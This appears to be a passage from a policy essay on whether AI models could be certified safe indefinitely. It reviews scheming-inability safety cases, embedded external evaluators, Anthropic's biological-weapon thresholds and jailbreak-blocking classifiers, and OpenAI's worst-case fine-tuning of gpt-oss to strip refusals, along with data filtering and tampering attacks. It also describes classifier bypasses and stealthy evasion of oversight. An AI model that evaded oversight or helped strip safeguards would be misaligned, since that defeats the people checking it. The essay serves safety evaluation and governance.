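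DeepMind's case applies to Gemini 2.5 Pro and its immediate successors over four months. Barrett and colleagues call this boundary informal because Phuong and colleagues don't tie it to anything measurable. Barrett and colleagues add that DeepMind will be trying to improve some of the abilities the case depends on the model lacking, since planning and an understanding of other minds make a model more useful. Freezing the model would remove this problem but not the case's other problems.

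The margin between people and the model on each test would have to be much clearer. Suppose five people try a stealth task and four succeed. The 95 percent confidence interval for the human success rate runs from 28 to 99 percent, so a model that succeeds 25 percent of the time could be just below the human rate or far below it. With 80 successes out of 100, the interval narrows to between 71 and 87 percent, and the gap is at least 46 points. The gap has to be large enough to allow for better elicitation in later years and for worse oversight, because the model needs less stealth to succeed when fewer people are watching.

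Barrett and colleagues list the kinds of event that should lead to a new assessment, such as a model update, a jump in capability, wider deployment or new information about threats. They also want a process for feeding near misses and odd behaviour back into the risk estimate. A frozen model never has an update, so the other triggers matter more. A regulator could attach them to the individual steps of the argument:

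| Step | What would defeat it in a later year | What the developer would have to record |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Ordinary oversight is enough | A severe incident, at any company, that took little stealth | Incidents and near misses |
| 2. The AI gets at least that much oversight | AI output outgrows the review team | The share of AI work that people check, and how many deliberately planted faults they catch |
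| 4. Harm requires awareness | A new scaffold gives the model the information it lacks | Every change to its tools, memory and permissions |
| 5. The model lacks stealth | It matches people when it has newer tools | Yearly tests of the whole system |
| 6. The model lacks awareness | It passes after weeks of accumulated notes | Tests that run over many sessions |

The developer and the regulator would have to agree on numerical thresholds in advance. For instance, the certificate could lapse automatically if reviewers caught fewer than 90 percent of planted faults in any quarter. Without such a rule, the developer could decide after each bad result that it wasn't bad enough for the certificate to lapse.

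Testers would also have to keep checking that the proxy tasks still represent the harm. Phuong and colleagues acknowledge that their stealth tasks take place in settings very different from those where a model might sabotage code or research. Testers could run many models through both the proxy tasks and a realistic exercise in an isolated copy of a company's systems. If every model that fails the tasks also fails the exercise, the tasks are useful evidence. A single model that fails the tasks but succeeds in the exercise would show that failing the tasks doesn't guarantee a model is incapable of the harm. Testers would need to repeat the comparison whenever a new scaffold came into use.

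Even a complete record would cover only this model in this company, and not a rival's model at the same capability level.

### Who could check the record

Outsiders can't see most of the evidence required in the table. Barrett and colleagues based their review on public documents, which don't show how many planted faults DeepMind's staff catch.

METR had better access when it reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. It received an unredacted copy and other materials, and it published reviews of both the February version and a revised one from March (METR, 2026). METR (2026) also reviewed Anthropic's argument about the risks of automated AI research, then updated its review in response to planned changes. These exchanges were close to the back-and-forth that DeepMind's reviewers lacked.

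A review of documents is still limited to what the company chooses to write down. Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for scheming, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside evaluators need to work inside the company. Until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo points out that a model may do harm inside the company long before then, and that the risk depends as much on the company's procedures as on the model.

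In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team "employee-like access" (*An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reports that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk staff. Sam Altman had promised "employee level" access at OpenAI too, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the resulting pilot as much more restrictive. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, names four assessors: Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The terms for three of the teams differ considerably.

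| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Close to that of the company's risk staff | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
| What the company can keep out of the public report | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not a finding just because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside the company |
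| What the evaluators can say about it | Whether they think a redaction is justified | How redactions affect their conclusions | Whether restrictions affected their conclusions |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports. Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Transluce takes no payment for the work, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on requests for more access.

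Transluce's ban on publishing results covers only models that the company hasn't released, so a similar rule wouldn't have applied to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google released. But under such a rule, evaluators who examined a model that a company used only internally couldn't tell the public what they found.

Of the other two assessors at OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities there. Goodfire studies the internals of models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, which to Mowshowitz looks a lot like contract work. He thinks OpenAI chose good partners and deserves credit for acting voluntarily, but that it hasn't kept Altman's promise.

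In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo Research plans to examine whether training rewarded a model for undermining its developers' control. This would be especially useful for a frozen model because its training history never changes, so one thorough investigation could serve for the life of the certificate, unless someone later found a better way to analyse that history. Apollo also plans to examine whether models have tried to undermine control while working inside the developer's company. Evaluators would have to repeat that part for as long as the model was in use.

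The OpenAI pilots are short, at four months for Apollo's team of six and six weeks for Transluce. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* offers a possible format for repeated checks. It assessed the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over four weeks, and the companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models. A regulator could require an assessment like this every year.

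An evaluator could easily confirm that the model hasn't changed by computing a digital fingerprint of its weights at each visit. Customers can't do this for a model that runs on the developer's servers, and Lee and colleagues warn that suppliers may update such models without notice. They propose that a government body or accredited third party validate each safety case, and that a registry keep the approved versions so auditors can trace changes.

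The regulator would also need the full findings. Transluce's unredacted report will go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, while the public will get a version redacted by OpenAI. A regulator with only the public version might not see the evidence that should end the certificate.

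## Why Claude Opus 4's tests could not rule out a danger

Google DeepMind argued that its model lacked the abilities it would need to scheme. In May 2025, Anthropic tried to show that Claude Opus 4 similarly lacked the ability to give beginners much help in making a biological weapon, but the company could no longer show this. Its tests didn't prove that the model was dangerous either. Anthropic released the model with stricter protections, which *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes as a precaution that the company might later withdraw.

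### The threshold and the burden of proof

Anthropic groups its protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. All its models before Claude Opus 4 were under ASL-2, which includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests and guarding its weights against opportunistic thieves. ASL-3 adds defences against persistent misuse and against theft by groups such as criminal hackers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) requires ASL-3 for a model that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

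Under this policy, Anthropic has to show that a model is below the threshold. Staff must make a convincing case that they have considered the most likely routes to harm, and their tests must provide strong evidence that the model lacks the necessary skills. Researchers with an attacker's resources must also fail to elicit those skills from a copy of the model without safety training. Staff also forecast how much the results might improve with further training and elicitation before the next round of tests. If they can't make the case, Anthropic treats the model as if it had crossed the threshold. Anthropic expected that a model might stay in this uncertain position for a "substantial period".

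A favourable result also expired, even if nobody retrained the model. Six months of progress in elicitation was enough to trigger a full reassessment, and Anthropic counted calendar months because it had no good way to measure that progress. A frozen model under ASL-2 would therefore have needed new tests about twice a year. The assessment also had to leave some margin in case a thief took the weights and trained them further.

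### Two days to write a plan

The most direct evidence came from an uplift trial, which measures how much better people do with a model than without it. In the trial, described in Anthropic's system card for Claude 4 (the technical document published with the release), contractors had up to two days to write a detailed plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only the internet, while the other groups also had Claude without its safeguards. Each group had 8 to 10 people, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded their plans.

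| Group | Average score | Score relative to control |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | 1 |
| Internet and Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Internet and Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had decided in advance that it would consider the risk acceptable below 2.8 and expect significant additional risk above 5. Opus 4's result was below 2.8, and every participant still made critical errors. But Anthropic judged the result too close to 2.8 to rule out the danger.

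The small groups support that judgment. If the control group had averaged 22.5 percent instead of 25, the ratio would have been 2.8. In a group of ten, one person scoring 25 points lower would make that difference. The extremes of the two ranges give ratios from 1.3 to 6.3. The trial also could not have reached the upper limit, because with a control score of 25 percent even perfect plans would have given a ratio of only 4.

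The other results were mixed. Deloitte's biosecurity staff questioned Opus 4 for three days and found that it substantially increased the risk at certain steps, though its mistakes would have stopped many attackers. On each of two long virology tasks, a score below 50 percent would rule the danger out and one above 80 percent would rule it in. Opus 4 scored 83 percent on one and 72 percent on the other. It beat human experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons, one fewer than its predecessor and far below the limit of 27. Some outside testers told Anthropic that the model was qualitatively different from any they had tested before.

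Anthropic was confident that Opus 4 did not reach the next threshold, which is the ability to substantially help a moderately resourced state's weapons programme. It also kept Sonnet 4 under ASL-2, although the trial participants had used an earlier version of Sonnet 4 that was probably weaker than the released one.

### Tests that every new model passes

Most of these were what Anthropic calls rule-out evaluations, which test for abilities that a dangerous model would need. A model that can't answer questions about virology is very unlikely to guide a beginner through making a weapon, so failing is good evidence of safety. Passing is much weaker evidence of danger, because guiding a beginner takes much more than answering questions.

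In an invented example, 99 percent of dangerous models and 50 percent of harmless ones pass a test. If a model is equally likely to be dangerous or harmless before the test, failing lowers the probability that it is dangerous to 2 percent, but passing raises it only to 66 percent. If AI improves until 95 percent of harmless models pass, passing raises the probability only to 51 percent, and hardly any models fail.

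Anthropic had already reached this point with a set of virology questions that include images. Human experts average 22.1 percent on these questions, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had scored higher, even though Anthropic considered it safe under ASL-2. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* finds the same pattern across public multiple-choice biology tests. Models mostly scored below experts on these tests in early 2023, and now score nearly perfectly on most of them.

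In February 2026, Anthropic published its first Risk Report, a regular assessment of the dangers from all its models. It gives the best results so far from the tests that Opus 4 had taken:

| Test | Limit | Claude Opus 4 | Best result by February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trial of written plans | 2.8 times the control score | 2.53 times | Not repeated |
| First virology task | 80% | 83% | 89% |
| Second virology task | 80% | 72% | 91% |
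| Four sets of questions on laboratory research | Human level on all four | Three of four | Four of four |

Cheaper models are catching up with larger ones. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that Anthropic keeps under ASL-2, scored 76 percent on the first virology task. A regulator who certified every model at Haiku's level would have little margin left on this test.

Repeated attempts are also difficult to score. On a set of questions about unusual biological engineering, Opus 4 averaged 45 percent, but its best answers out of 30 attempts scored 81 percent. Anthropic used the average because an attacker couldn't tell which answers were right. This is reasonable today, but a new tool for checking answers would make the higher figure more relevant, even if the model stayed the same.

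### Beginners in a laboratory

Trials with people are more informative than quizzes because, as Anthropic argues, they can compare a model with what an attacker would otherwise use, usually the internet. But such trials were rare. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) lists one for only one of seven leading developers, Anthropic. Writing a plan is also much easier than carrying it out, which takes manual skill, materials and persistence. Experts disagree about how much of a barrier the manual skill is.

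The research organisation Active Site ran a more realistic trial between June and August 2025, published as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). It randomly assigned 153 beginners to work either with AI models or with only the internet on harmless laboratory tasks that stand in for the work of producing a virus. In the AI group, 5.2 percent completed the core sequence, compared with 6.6 percent in the internet-only group, a difference of about one person. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks, but none of these differences was statistically significant. For a typical task, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the success rate by 1.4, with a 95 percent credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62.

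This is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most beginners into competent virologists, but it doesn't rule out substantial help, because the interval includes more than a doubling of the success rate. Because so few people finish, researchers would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in completion from 6 to 12 percent. That is more than four times as many as Active Site had. They would all need laboratory space, supplies, supervision and weeks of time, and developers would have released newer models by the time the results came out.

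A cap would make such trials more worthwhile. If a model stayed in use for ten years, researchers could spend a year or two studying it and finish while people were still using it. They would still have to repeat the trial as people got better at using AI and new laboratory tools appeared.

### A safety case that needs maintenance

By February 2026, Anthropic was no longer trying to show that its strongest models lacked the ability. It hadn't repeated the uplift trial for Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. Anthropic reserves these costly trials for models behind the frontier, where a good result could still justify lighter protections. Any model at least as capable as Opus 4 automatically gets ASL-3 protections, and the case for its safety depends on them.

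Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) had set out that case when Opus 4 came out. The main protection is a set of classifiers, separate language models that read what users and Claude write and block a narrow range of harmful biological information. Anthropic assumes that a beginner would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it worries most about universal jailbreaks, methods that get past the safeguards on question after question without making the model's answers worse. If a beginner could get a complete plan in one session and then work without AI, Anthropic would be less confident in its protections.

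The classifiers need constant work. Anthropic pays up to $45,000 for each new universal jailbreak, and more than 100 hackers a month take part. When somebody finds one, the company generates similar attacks, trains the classifiers to block them and aims to finish within days or weeks. It has also changed the classifiers repeatedly to make them stronger and cheaper. It exempts some customers from them, including up to 10,000 users at one life sciences company. In 2025 it called reviewing conversations afterward an important backstop, but by February 2026 it had made this a lower priority because the results weren't useful enough.

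The first Risk Report put the risk that Anthropic's models would contribute to a chemical or biological catastrophe at "very low but not negligible". Six months later, Anthropic corrected this to "low". The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* explains why. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting meant for internal use disabled the classifiers on the platforms where contractors rate Claude's answers. Outside vendors had vetted the roughly 50,000 people with access, often poorly. The setting also turned off logging, so nobody noticed.

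Anthropic then had another Claude model search the old conversations. It flagged 1,197 as high risk. The company's own teams produced 757 of these, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic thinks the gap is very unlikely to have increased the real danger, but concludes that there are probably more such gaps than it had assumed. The Next Web reports a second failure on the same platforms, in which contractors obtained a key that let them use Claude Mythos Preview without the biological classifiers for about two weeks. An outsider tipped off Anthropic, which shut down the access within 90 minutes.

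Both failures defeated any argument that safeguards made the model safe, though an argument that the model was incapable of the harm could still have held. A regulator who had issued an indefinite certificate in May 2025 because of the classifiers would have been wrong about 133 million exchanges. To discover the error, inspectors would have had to send harmless test requests through every route to the model, including those used only by staff and contractors, and check that the classifiers blocked them.

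Anthropic's 2025 policy already treats safeguards as temporary, since management must reapprove them at least once a year. If they are inadequate and no quick substitute works, the company must withdraw the model, or delete the weights if the problem is security. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) makes Risk Reports central and provides for external review of them. According to The Next Web, a trust that helps govern Anthropic can demand an outside audit but hadn't done so by August.

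### Weights in storage

A developer can turn off its classifiers when it stops serving a model, but it still has to protect the weights, because a stolen copy would run without classifiers. The certificate's conditions would therefore have to last until the developer deleted every copy or the model's help no longer mattered.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 protections* says the company uses more than 100 security measures. One of them limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold the weights. If a model took up one terabyte and a thief could send out only 10 megabits per second, copying it would take more than nine days, which gives the security team time to notice. Smaller models need a tighter limit, and better compression would shorten the theft.

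ASL-3 security is not meant to stop attacks by states that specifically target Anthropic. In the month Opus 4 came out, Anthropic also excluded all sophisticated insiders, meaning those who can get access to the systems that process the weights. These exclusions may be reasonable for a model that would add little to what a state can already do. But even a 1 percent yearly risk of theft would grow to 26 percent over 30 years.

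### A second threshold and a pause

Anthropic later had the same difficulty with a higher threshold. Its system card for Claude Mythos 5 concludes that the model doesn't reach the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, but calls this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". Anthropic thinks Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

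The Next Web reports that the threshold has also changed, from AI that could "significantly help" such attackers to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. Anthropic's models may meet the old description but not the new one. The new wording may describe the danger better, but a company that can redefine the threshold as its models approach it has a lot of control over whether they are judged to cross it. Under a cap, someone other than the company would have to keep the definition fixed.

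*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, August 2026) reported Anthropic's view that it didn't need to pause its most capable models as long as it followed the safeguards in its latest report. By November, Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (CyberScoop, 2026) quotes Dario Amodei explaining that the misuse classifiers were "not yet at the standard" that more capable models require. The pause lasts until the classifiers improve and has already delayed some launches. Anthropic also limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring.

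The release pause is separate from the delay of at least six weeks in training the next model, which Amodei announced in the same essay. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that no particular incident led to the training delay.

The pause applies to new models, so existing models stay on sale. Anthropic is in effect judging that its classifiers are good enough for the existing models but not for the next ones. For a cap at the current level to be safe, the classifiers would have to remain good enough for the existing models as long as the cap lasted, even against jailbreaks nobody has invented yet. Amodei himself writes that whether someone can misuse an AI to build a biological weapon depends on the developer's safeguards and how it tests them.

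### Whether precaution needs proof

One can object that Anthropic restricted Opus 4 without good evidence that it was dangerous. Every participant in the uplift trial made critical errors, the later laboratory trial found no significant benefit from AI, and Anthropic admits that it is hard to infer from strong test scores how much a model would help a real attacker. The classifiers also sometimes block legitimate biologists. If taken far enough, Anthropic's reasoning would justify restricting almost any model, since no trial can prove that a model gives no help at all.

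The argument for precaution is that unnecessary safeguards would do far less harm than a catastrophe they could have prevented. Anthropic cites an estimate that Covid-19 reduced world economic output by $13.8 trillion compared with earlier forecasts. Suppose safeguards cost $100 million a year, which is an invented but generous figure. They would pay for themselves if they reduced the yearly chance of a similar catastrophe by one in 138,000. The safeguards are also narrow and reversible, and Anthropic said it might remove them if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold. It also wanted to practise using them before they became essential.

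The burden of proof also affects whether companies pay for research. A company that wants lighter restrictions has a reason to fund a larger trial if an unknown danger counts as a danger. If the unknown counts as safe, the cheapest choice is not to run one, and in 2025 six of the seven leading developers apparently hadn't run one.

Precaution seems right for safeguards like these. The objection is stronger against permanently banning a whole level of capability, which sacrifices far more than a filter does and would be hard to reverse if no trial could satisfy the regulator. So the regulator should say in advance how much uplift it would accept, for instance no more than a 50 percent increase in beginners' success at laboratory tasks, and how large a trial would have to be to show that uplift is within that limit.

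## How OpenAI tested gpt-oss, a model that cannot be recalled

Anthropic can keep repairing its classifiers for Claude Opus 4 and withdraw the model if the classifiers fail. OpenAI gave up both options for gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, when it published the weights for anyone to download. Its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) acknowledges that attackers could retrain the model to do harm, and that OpenAI would then have no way to add protections or "revoke access".

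Publishing a model's weights is the closest thing today to certifying it indefinitely. The gpt-oss-120b file is about 65 gigabytes, which takes an hour and a half to download on a 100-megabit connection, and the model runs on a single large AI chip. A downloaded copy stays the same unless its owner changes it, and nobody can find and delete every copy. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) writes in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publishing a dangerous model's weights creates a "persistent and irreversible" risk of misuse. OpenAI never claimed that gpt-oss would be safe forever, but its decision to publish has to remain sound for as long as people keep copies.

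### Training the model to do its worst

Developers of open-weight models had mostly reported how often the released version refuses harmful requests, but refusal rates are little help in predicting how a retrained version will behave. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tried to make gpt-oss-120b as dangerous as they could before OpenAI released it. They imagined an attacker who had machine learning expertise, good reinforcement learning software, specialist data and a computing budget of millions of dollars, but who could not build an equally good model from scratch.

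OpenAI began by rewarding gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did as well as before on a general science test. For biology, OpenAI then trained it to search the web while it reasoned, using several specialist datasets. In one, the model had to find mistakes that OpenAI's o3 had inserted into laboratory protocols. For cybersecurity, OpenAI trained it on 264 hacking puzzles, which it could solve using a command line and a web browser.

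OpenAI calls a model "High" in biology if it can give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. It had judged o3 to be below that threshold, so o3 served as the main comparison. The retrained model did as follows on OpenAI's own biology tests:

| Test | Against human experts | Against o3 | Against other open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers about creating a biological threat | Better | Worse | About the same |
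| Obscure practical knowledge | Better than most, worse than their consensus | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Mistakes in published protocols | Worse | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
| Mistakes in unpublished protocols | Worse | Worse | Clearly better |

SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, ran four more tests with OpenAI. On average the retrained model did about as well as o3, and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access.

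The cybersecurity training hardly helped. Scores on professional-level puzzles rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks without hints. The original gpt-oss had never refused these tests, so the training had no refusals to remove. Most failures came from general weaknesses, as the model misjudged time limits, used tools badly and gave up too early on promising approaches.

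Wallace and colleagues also estimated how far repetition could take an attacker. They fitted this curve to the chance of solving a professional-level puzzle within *k* attempts:

1 − (1 − *p*)^(*k*^*α*)

Here *p* is the chance of success on one attempt, and *α* allows for attempts that fail for the same reason. If *α* were 0.5, 367 attempts would be equivalent to only about 19 independent ones. The fitted curve reaches a 75 percent success rate at 367 attempts. Someone searching published code for security holes could make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay hidden in a live network probably couldn't.

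OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the retrained versions were below High in both fields. The company also decided that the release wouldn't significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, because on most tests at least one existing open model came close to gpt-oss.

METR (2025) reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, limited to changes OpenAI could make within 14 working days. OpenAI responded to the most urgent ones by adding training data, checks and explanations, but it didn't publish the scores at which a model counts as High. It told METR it had set biology thresholds in advance but didn't reveal them. Outsiders can therefore see roughly how the retrained model scored, but not how far those scores are from a dangerous level.

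### From OpenAI's best effort to anyone's

Few attackers have OpenAI's staff or training software, so the study is good evidence about what most attackers could have done with gpt-oss in its first months. It is much weaker evidence that nobody will ever do more with the model than OpenAI did.

OpenAI's models were already close to its High threshold in biology. Less than three weeks before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI had decided to treat a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in that field. METR points out that o3 had beaten the expert baseline on three of the four biology tests OpenAI then used, and fell short only at finding mistakes in published protocols. OpenAI's judgment about gpt-oss therefore depended heavily on this one narrow skill, for which Wallace and colleagues had to make up much of the training data. Somebody who collected thousands of real mistakes from laboratories might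 train the model better.

Some attackers will also have more money. OpenAI used 2.1 million chip-hours to train gpt-oss-120b, which would cost $4.2 million at $2 per chip-hour. At the upper end of its budget, the imagined attacker could therefore buy as much computation as the original training run used. This attacker mainly lacks expertise, which tends to spread. The person who makes the model more dangerous may not intend harm. METR gives the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. A criminal could then download them for free, but OpenAI's threat model excluded this case.

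Training methods also keep improving. Ivanov found that newer open models beat older ones with the same pretraining loss. Much of that improvement presumably comes from better post-training, and some of the same methods would probably work on gpt-oss.

Attackers could also improve a model by training it on data from stronger models. Wallace and colleagues tried this for cybersecurity, using successful solutions from a precursor of o3, and saw no improvement. Later attackers will have stronger models to copy. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that the American company Thinking Machines used data from existing open models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.5, in the last phase of training its own model, Inkling. Models with published weights are especially useful to an attacker because no company can see the requests. Copying has limits, though. The Decoder's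 *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain why a later Kimi model is so far behind at hacking.

Wallace and colleagues used simple scaffolds and say better ones might have raised the scores. That seems likely for cybersecurity, since a scaffold can keep track of time limits and stop a model from abandoning a good idea.

Attackers would probably rather start with the stronger open models that now exist than with gpt-oss, but that doesn't make gpt-oss safe. If a cap stopped the supply of stronger models, people who wanted to do harm would have more reason to keep working on the old ones.

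OpenAI can't monitor modified copies that people run on private machines, so even a long period without reported incidents would reveal little about what those copies can do.

### Absolute risk and added risk

OpenAI's two release questions correspond to two different criteria. Let *W* be the score a model could reach after the worst realistic retraining, *H* the score at which it becomes dangerous, and *B* the best score anyone can already get from a published model. The absolute criterion is

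*W* < *H*

and the criterion for added risk, often called marginal risk, is

*W* − *B* < *d*

where *d* is the largest increase the developer will accept.

The added risk of gpt-oss shrank while OpenAI was still testing it. At first the company compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1, and SecureBio found that the retrained gpt-oss generally did better. Then two more Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out, and OpenAI found in follow-up tests that they were competitive with the retrained gpt-oss. Although gpt-oss was as capable as before, its release looked less consequential because *B* had risen.

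*B* can rise but can't easily fall, because nobody can withdraw published weights. Suppose the accepted increase is 4 points, and ten developers in turn each release a model 3 points better than the best one available. Every release passes, and together they raise the best available score by 30 points. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and say developers should also consider absolute risk.

A single company can still reasonably ask how much risk its own release would add. If OpenAI had withheld gpt-oss, people could still have downloaded Kimi K2. The comparison was also somewhat unfavourable to gpt-oss, since Wallace and colleagues didn't retrain the rival models, and retraining would probably have improved those too.

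But low added risk can't justify declaring a capability level safe indefinitely. Once one model at that level is public, a second with similar abilities adds almost no risk, however dangerous the level is. A regulator who relied on added risk would approve every later model at that level because the first was already public, and would still need to show that the first was safe in absolute terms.

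Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) says the company based its decision to release Inkling mainly on added risk, but it calls a finding that a model doesn't advance dangerous capabilities "important but not sufficient". The company also considered whether Inkling would make harm easier because people can customise it and give it images and sound. Two models with the same test scores can differ in how many people are able to misuse them.

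### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer could also try to build a model that is hard to make dangerous. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several small models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, and removed text related to biological weapons from the training data of some of them. Their software flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list. The strictest version dropped every flagged document, about 8 percent of the pre-training data. A milder one used a classifier to keep harmless flagged documents in the last phase of training. Filtering took less than 1 percent of the computation used for training, and the filtered models did as well as unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects.

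O'Brien and colleagues then tried to restore the removed knowledge by training the filtered models on 305 million tokens of relevant scientific text. This took about 10,000 steps, each of which adjusts the weights once. The models still did worse than the unfiltered one on questions about the removed topics. Safeguards that developers add after pre-training usually fail within a few hundred steps. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia articles was enough to make some of these safeguards fail, but it had no such effect on the filtered models.

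For a frozen model, this is more useful evidence than a record of refusals because it suggests that the weights lack the knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues say such results could support an inability argument in a safety case.

The resistance is still modest in absolute terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two chips, or roughly $100 at $3 per chip-hour. O'Brien and colleagues concede that an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They think good training data may be the real obstacle, since the dataset they used and its accompanying tests cost more than $200,000 to produce. But if such data leaks or is posted online, other attackers can use it without paying to produce it.

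Filtering also fails when the model can look things up. Given a passage containing the answer, the filtered models did well on questions about the removed topics. Circuit breaking, a kind of training that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, made models worse at using such passages. No defence withstood fine-tuning and supplied passages together. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could read the same documents without AI, so the model's help may be small. That help would be greater if the model were better than the person at understanding and combining the documents.

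Filtering probably works best for specific facts that appear in a small share of documents. It doesn't reliably prevent bad behaviour such as toxic language, and it would be hard to apply to the hospital model, whose ability to break into networks depends largely on general programming skill. The experiments also used small models and multiple-choice questions, so it isn't clear how well filtering would work for a model that can infer the missing facts.

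OpenAI had tried a weaker form of data filtering with gpt-oss, removing some hazardous material and roughly halving several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that the halving made no clear difference. The model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, whose biology data hadn't been cut in the same way. Half of a large dataset may still be enough to learn from, whereas O'Brien and colleagues tried to remove nearly everything on a narrow subject.

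Later work gives little reason to think that other defences last longer. *TamperBench* (2026) tests 21 open models against nine attacks. It notes that researchers often report that their defences survive thousands or tens of thousands of steps of retraining, but that the best last only several hundred when other people attack them. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) also calls leading defences brittle. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody yet knows whether a model can resist retraining well enough to seriously hinder misuse.

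### Testing the open models of 2026

*Open Technical Problems* lists gpt-oss as the only leading open-weight model whose developer had reported this kind of hostile retraining before release. Thinking Machines has since described a similar study of Inkling, published in July 2026. The company also had four outside organisations test the model, including FAR.AI for weapons and hacking and Apollo Research for scheming. It concluded that Inkling was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models.

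But Inkling was not among the most capable models, and there is less evidence about stronger ones. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. Three weeks later, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), found that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, released in February. Z.ai had reported no results for hacking ability or safeguards. GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests but none of ten tasks that involved writing working exploits (programs that take advantage of a security hole). The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model also refused none of the hacking and biology tasks set by SaferAI, a safety nonprofit.

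CAISI didn't remove the model's trained refusals or retrain it to be more dangerous, and AISI made no special effort to elicit its full ability. Their results are closer to a minimum estimate of the model's abilities than to a worst case. If the tests had revealed an intolerable danger, people would already have had the weights.

Governments tested the next leading open model before its developer published the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* covers a model that the Chinese company Moonshot released as a service on July 16, with the weights due by July 27. TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 scored 32 percent on a test of exploit writing, compared with 24 percent for GLM-5.2. In 41 tasks involving the software that runs web programs in Chrome, it never managed to run code of its choice, while the best comparison models did so in 20 on average.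 Its safeguards didn't stop it from trying. The agencies ran only some of their tests because of how the model was hosted. Moonshot has since published the weights.

By November, GLM 5.3 was hacking versions of Firefox on its own, as Bogaart and colleagues described. The tests differ, so this result doesn't measure the improvement since July. But a developer who considers only the risk a model adds to that of models already available could now justify publishing one that would have been a significant advance in the summer.

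The gap between open and closed models is also shrinking. AISI estimates that the best open models it tested were 4 to 7 months behind the leading closed ones at hacking, compared with 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. It doesn't know whether the gap will stay this small, especially after Claude Mythos Preview's large jump in April. If it does, abilities that a company now keeps behind classifiers will be available without them in well under a year. So a cap that allows models at today's level because their developers have good safeguards would also have to ban publishing the weights of models at that level.

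## What audits of models with planted secrets have found

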